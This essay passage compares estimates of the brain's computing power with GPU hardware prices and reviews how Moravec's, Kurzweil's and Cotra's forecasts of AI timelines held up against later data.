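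The number of calculations per cycle can also depend on the cycle rate. A program that runs 10 cycles per second instead of 100 receives ten times as many spikes in each cycle. If it does one calculation per spike, it needs 70,000 calculations per cycle instead of 7,000, and the total stays at 2 × 10^14. The cycle rate affects the total only through work that the program repeats every cycle, such as updating idle synapses or checking whether a threshold has been crossed. Kurzweil assumes a fixed 3,000 calculations per cycle, as if all the work were of this kind, so his total may be more sensitive to the cycle rate than it needs to be.

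### Why the level of description matters most

The range of 10^12 to 10^16 assumes that a program can replace a whole group of neurons, and it hardly allows for this being wrong. A program that updates every synapse would need 700,000 calculations per cycle. A typical error of 1 in the exponent gives a chance of less than 1 percent that a cycle takes that many. Someone who thinks such a program may be necessary would put that chance far higher.

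The disagreement is about which parts of the brain's anatomy a program must copy, so better measurements of that anatomy can't settle it. Suppose there is a four in five chance that modelling groups of neurons is enough, with a central estimate of 10^14, and a one in five chance that a program has to follow individual cells and synapses at every millisecond, with a central estimate of 10^17. Give both estimates a typical error of 1.2 orders of magnitude. Compared with using the first estimate alone, including the second raises the top of the 90 percent range from 10^16 to nearly 10^18, while the bottom stays at about 10^12. Removing all uncertainty about the number of recognizers would lower the top by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

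It may seem odd to give the level of description so much weight, because published estimates that all count spikes at synapses also differ enormously. According to Carlsmith, they run from about 10^12 to 10^17, and he attributes the variation mainly to the synapse counts and firing rates that people chose. The two ends of his list show how this happens. In 1996 Robert Freitas multiplied 10 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 spikes per second. He counted one bit per spike and divided by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's words:

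10^10 × 10^3 × 10 ÷ 64 = 1.6 × 10^12

Bostrom's figure of 2.5 × 10^17 is about 160,000 times as high. He used ten times as many neurons, five times as many synapses per neuron and ten times the firing rate, which together give a factor of 500. The remaining factor of 320 comes from counting five bits per spike and treating each bit as a separate operation.

Researchers have since resolved much of the disagreement over the biological figures. Neuron counts for the whole brain now differ by less than a factor of two, and the brain's energy supply is too small for neurons to average 100 spikes per second. But the number of operations equivalent to one spike is as uncertain as it was in the 1990s, and some people have chosen much smaller units of computation. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard suggested that the brain's proteins might count as processors, which led him to an estimate of 10^21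 calculations per second.

Carlsmith points out that the estimates based on spikes share one basic approach, so if it is wrong, none of them is a good guide. The same is true of estimates that replace groups of neurons with short programs. Trying every plausible value of Kurzweil's three inputs shows how much his answer can change if the neocortex works as he believes, but not how likely it is to work that way.

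## What the forecasts got right about hardware and about AI

Moravec and Kurzweil used the figure of 10^14 operations per second to forecast when cheap computers would be as powerful as a brain, and Kurzweil also named a year for human-level AI. The hardware forecasts are easy to check against published speeds and prices. The AI forecasts are harder to judge because AI depends on more than computing power.

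### What $1,000 buys

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, came out in January 2025. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, the card has 21,760 cores that run at up to 2.41 billion cycles per second. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, so the peak speed is

21,760 cores × 2 operations × 2.41 billion cycles = 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s

This is the speed for 32-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives the same figure. NVIDIA also advertises 3.4 × 10^15 "AI" operations per second, which is 32 times higher but relies on much shorter number formats, some as short as four bits.

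TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the card's launch price as $1,999. In 2025, then, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, half of what Moravec forecast in 1998 for the 2020s. But American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so his $1,000 is about $2,000 in today's money, and at that price the card matched his forecast almost exactly.

The RTX 5090 has since become much more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reported that price for the United States in 2026. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) put the cheapest one in Germany at over €5,200 in September, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35 percent in three months. Moravec had expected computing to keep getting cheaper at an accelerating rate. In 2020, Carlsmith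 compared his estimates with the V100, which cost about $10,000 and reached 10^14 FLOP/s only with 16-bit numbers. By early 2025 that speed cost a fifth as much, but at late 2026 prices it costs half as much.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $10 million before 2010 | Correct: Virginia Tech did it for about $6 million in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | Correct, several years early |
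| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s | Correct in 2025 after inflation, but not at 2026 prices |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 by 2023 | Wrong by a factor of several hundred |
| Kurzweil, 2012: personal computers routinely at 10^14 well before 2020 | Wrong by at least five years |
| Kurzweil, 2012: human-level AI by 2029 | Three years to go |

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were much less accurate than Moravec's. On the question-and-answer page for *How to Create a Mind*, he estimated that a routine desktop computer of 2012 performed about 10^10 calculations per second. Reaching 10^14 by the end of the decade would have meant doubling about every six months, twice the pace Moravec had seen in the late 1990s. NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2020 reached about 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The first NVIDIA gaming card to pass 10^14 was the RTX 5090, a luxury product, not a routine computer.

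Reaching the 2 × 10^16 calculations per second that he had earlier forecast for $1,000 would take about 190 of these cards, or $380,000 at the launch price. Even if each of NVIDIA's low-precision AI operations counts as a calculation, it would take six cards, or $12,000. The forecast would also have been wrong with a target of 10^14 calculations per second. His method would then have given a date well before 2023, but even in 2025 $1,000 bought only about half that speed.

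### Memory and bandwidth

A card reaches its peak speed only if the numbers it needs arrive in time. The RTX 5090 can move about 1.8 terabytes per second between its memory and its processor, or 450 billion 32-bit numbers. To keep the card's cores busy, a program has to use each number it fetches about 230 times. Many graphics and AI programs reuse numbers heavily, but a program that does one calculation for each spike at a synapse may need a new number every time.

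The table compares the card with two designs. Kurzweil's design stores 72 bytes for each of 300 million recognizers, and the program reads all of them 100 times per second. The other stores one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, as Moravec assumed in his memory estimate, and reads each byte once per second, when a spike arrives.

| | Kurzweil's design | Cards needed | One byte per synapse | Cards needed |
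|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 9 × 10^13 | 1 | 10^14 | 1 |
| Memory | 22 gigabytes | 1 | 100,000 gigabytes | 3,100 |
| Data read per second | 2.2 terabytes | 1.2 | 100 terabytes | 56 |

One card could run Kurzweil's neocortex at about 83 cycles per second, just short of the required 100, because its memory is slightly too slow. The synapse design would need over 3,000 cards just to hold its data, and they would cost more than $6 million at the launch price. Moravec's forecast was therefore right about speed but far too optimistic about memory, if a machine needs as much memory as he thought the brain has.

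### Does computing power set the pace of AI?

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves at the rate at which researchers get faster computers. One of his examples was software that reads printed text. Good programs appeared in the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on features that programmers had built by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In his 2004 account of his forecasts, he added that AI researchers had been stuck with computers of about 1 MIPS for decades, and that robots began to drive long distances only after computers reached 100 MIPS in the 1990s.

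The history fits his view, but it doesn't show how much progress came from faster computers and how much from better ideas, because both improved over the same years. To show that software also improves quickly, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, so a forecast based only on hardware would have missed most of the improvement.

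The best-known case against forecasts of this kind is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist of AI risk, argues with Moravec, Kurzweil and later forecasters. He says that the computing power needed to build AI falls as researchers learn more, and that AI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets this falling requirement. The brain shows roughly how much computing evolution used in a very different design, but not how much a human engineer needs at any given level of knowledge or how fast that amount is falling.

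Yudkowsky compares predicting AI from operations per second to predicting it from electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use power so differently. Yudkowsky thinks matching the brain's operations per second is equally meaningless.

The electricity example goes too far, because engineers could supply 20 watts long before they had any useful AI, so a shortage of electricity never held anyone back. A shortage of computing power clearly did hold back many AI programs, including Moravec's own. But Yudkowsky is right that knowing how much computing power a mind needs doesn't tell us when someone will build one.

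His account of Moravec is less fair. The Moravec in the dialogue predicts strong AI for 2010, when a supercomputer was due to reach his 1988 figure of 10^13 operations per second. Several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano quoted the book, where Moravec expected that speed in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of AI somewhere between those dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about AI forecasts, found that in the same book Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by 2038. Gwern Branwen pointed out that in 1998 Moravec treated cheap computing power as something researchers needed before they could start, and did not say how long the rest would take. Moravec had also written that nobody would waste a supercomputer on work that any person could do.

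Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have changed his argument by 1998 because his earlier forecast was starting to look unlikely. But the passage Christiano quoted was from the 1988 book.

### Hardware, software and chess

The researcher Carl Shulman defended using hardware growth to forecast AI. He argued that the computing power available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware is the largest source of change and deserves the most attention, especially since faster machines also help people find better software.

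Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether older methods could match newer ones if they had more computing power. She doubted that any amount would let Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that much of the value of a new method is that it can use more.

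A test with chess programs that Christiano commissioned shows why the two sides find it hard to agree. It compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power, but hardware mattered more, because modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of much more than 1,000. Software mattered far more for playing as well as the best programs of 2015, because nobody could realistically run the old program fast enough to reach that level.

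The brain estimate has the same difficulty, because we can't predict from it how capable a computer with that much power would be. A 1995 chess program would have played better on a much faster computer, but a forecaster who knew only the computer's speed could not have predicted how well. Moravec's argument is more convincing if researchers keep finding methods that can use the extra power, as they have in AI since about 2012.

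### From running a mind to training one

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the brain's estimated computing speed only as a starting point for estimating the much larger amount of computation needed for training.

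One simple way to make this estimate is to count how much computing a brain does while a person grows up. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) worked it out in the comments:

10^14 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^23 FLOP

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more computing than a 30-year-old's brain has done by Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second. Yet GPT-3 couldn't do most of what a 30-year-old can. Either Moravec's figure is too low or people learn far more efficiently than GPT-3 did. People also start with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

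A cheap computer with the power of a brain was not enough because, by the same numbers, one machine at 10^14 FLOP/s would have needed about 95 years to train GPT-3. The large factory computer that Moravec imagined in 1998, a thousand times as fast, would have done it in 35 days. He had the right idea about how companies would train AI, but he tied his forecast to the price of the small machine.

Cotra gave more weight to estimates that start with a neural network about as large as the brain and ask how much training it would need. In simplified form,

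training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per example × number of examples

The comments on her update include a figure of 22 trillion for the number of examples. If the network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and each example lasts one second, training takes 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If each example is a task that lasts an hour, training takes 8 × 10^31 FLOP, 3,600 times as much. Using Moravec's 10^14 instead of Carlsmith's 10^15 lowers both results by a factor of ten, so the length of the tasks can matter far more than the choice between the two figures.

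Cotra combined several such estimates with forecasts of chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Yudkowsky thought her report repeated Moravec's mistake with an extra step. He noted that her median was about 30 years away, and that the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years in the future. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report gave a rough upper limit on how long strong AI would take, because once a company can afford to train AI by brute force, it will probably do so unless somebody has already found a cheaper way. He also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive compared with the common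 view in 1988 that AI was nowhere close.

Yudkowsky expected that GPT-3's design, even scaled up to the size of a brain, would not get much beyond the level of a GPT-4, which has so far proved wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that AI has kept improving mostly as Cotra assumed, through more computing power and steadily better algorithms. But Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than she did.

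### How Cotra's forecast changed

Cotra's largest error had nothing to do with the brain. She and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected the effective computing power behind the largest AI systems to grow about 3.6-fold each year. "Effective" means that the figure includes gains from better algorithms. Data from the research group Epoch AI later put the growth at 10.7-fold:

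3.6 (more computing) × 3.0 (better algorithms) ≈ 10.7

Cotra had expected better algorithms to contribute a factor of only about 1.3 per year. She relied mainly on one study of how far the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and later work found much faster gains on harder ones. When John Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the median date moved from 2043 to about 2030.

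Fast growth also makes the brain estimate less important. A tenfold error in that estimate changes the forecast date by 1.8 years if effective computing grows 3.6-fold each year, and by about one year if it grows 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, Carlsmith's whole range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans less than four years of growth. Kurzweil made the same argument in 2001, but it holds only while the growth continues.

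In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, partly because she no longer thought AI had to automate all of science to be transformative. AI that could do most AI research might be enough, because it could then speed up the rest. She now works at METR, which tests AI systems by measuring how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10 percent. By full automation she meant that a company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed.

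Her recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do, and others have made the same change. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, describes how the original model used METR's measurements to set the amount of effective computing needed for an AI that could replace human programmers. The people who first estimated the brain's computing power had no AI whose progress they could extrapolate this way. Forecasters now do, so they have less need for the brain as a guide.

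### Counting digital workers

An estimate of the computing needed to run a mind is still useful for a different question: how much work could AI do once it exists? Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that tries to answer this, and it credits Moravec's 1976 essay and Cotra's report as inspirations. For each kind of task that AI can do, the model calculates

number of digital workers = computing power assigned to the task ÷ computing power needed to do one person's work

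If companies assigned 10^21 FLOP/s to a task and one person's work needed 10^15, they would have a million digital workers. With Moravec's 10^14, they would have 10 million. An error in the brain estimate may barely change when AI arrives, but it changes the supply of digital labour by the same factor.

In the model, harder tasks need more computing, and a system with too little training for a task can sometimes compensate by computing for longer when it does the task. If the task calls for ten times as much training as the system has had, the computing needed to do it might rise tenfold. If the shortfall is too large, the system can't do the task at all. A single estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't reflect these differences, but it gives a plausible starting value.

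### Today's AI beside 10^14

The companies behind the leading AI models don't publish how much computing it takes to run them, so any comparison with the brain rests on assumptions. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Each token takes roughly two FLOP for every parameter the model uses, where a parameter is a number set by training. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters, so each token takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. The table shows the computing speed needed to run a model of that size and larger ones, at about the pace of human speech and at a faster pace typical of a chatbot.

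| Parameters used per token | FLOP/s at 4 tokens per second | FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 1.75 trillion | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| 17.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^15 |

One copy of a leading 2026 model working at the pace of human speech needs less than 10^14 FLOP/s, unless the model uses far more than ten times as many parameters per token as GPT-3. At 50 tokens per second, it may need somewhat more than 10^14 FLOP/s, but still less than Carlsmith's 10^15. The calculation leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, and a company may run many copies at once on one problem.

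These models can do much skilled work. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them on every attempt. Other AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a processor), which would take a person weeks or months, though the results had flaws. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI now often finishes even very large software projects when the result is easy to check. AI has also solved important problems in mathematics, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists one such breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's main evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

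AI still struggles to run a business, according to the same list. In March, Cotra judged it worse than human researchers at choosing what to investigate and at coming up with original ideas, and AI companies still employ people for both. Language models also don't do what Moravec's robot would have to do, such as walking through a crowded room or repairing a tap. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 AI would match people at everything they still did better in 2012, which it has not done yet.

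The abilities of current AI systems are evidence that 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for many kinds of intellectual work, as long as far more computing has first gone into training. They are weaker evidence about the brain, because a language model may need much more or much less computing than the brain to do the same work. The models also lack some abilities that people have, and nobody knows whether closing those gaps will take more computing power, better training or a different design.
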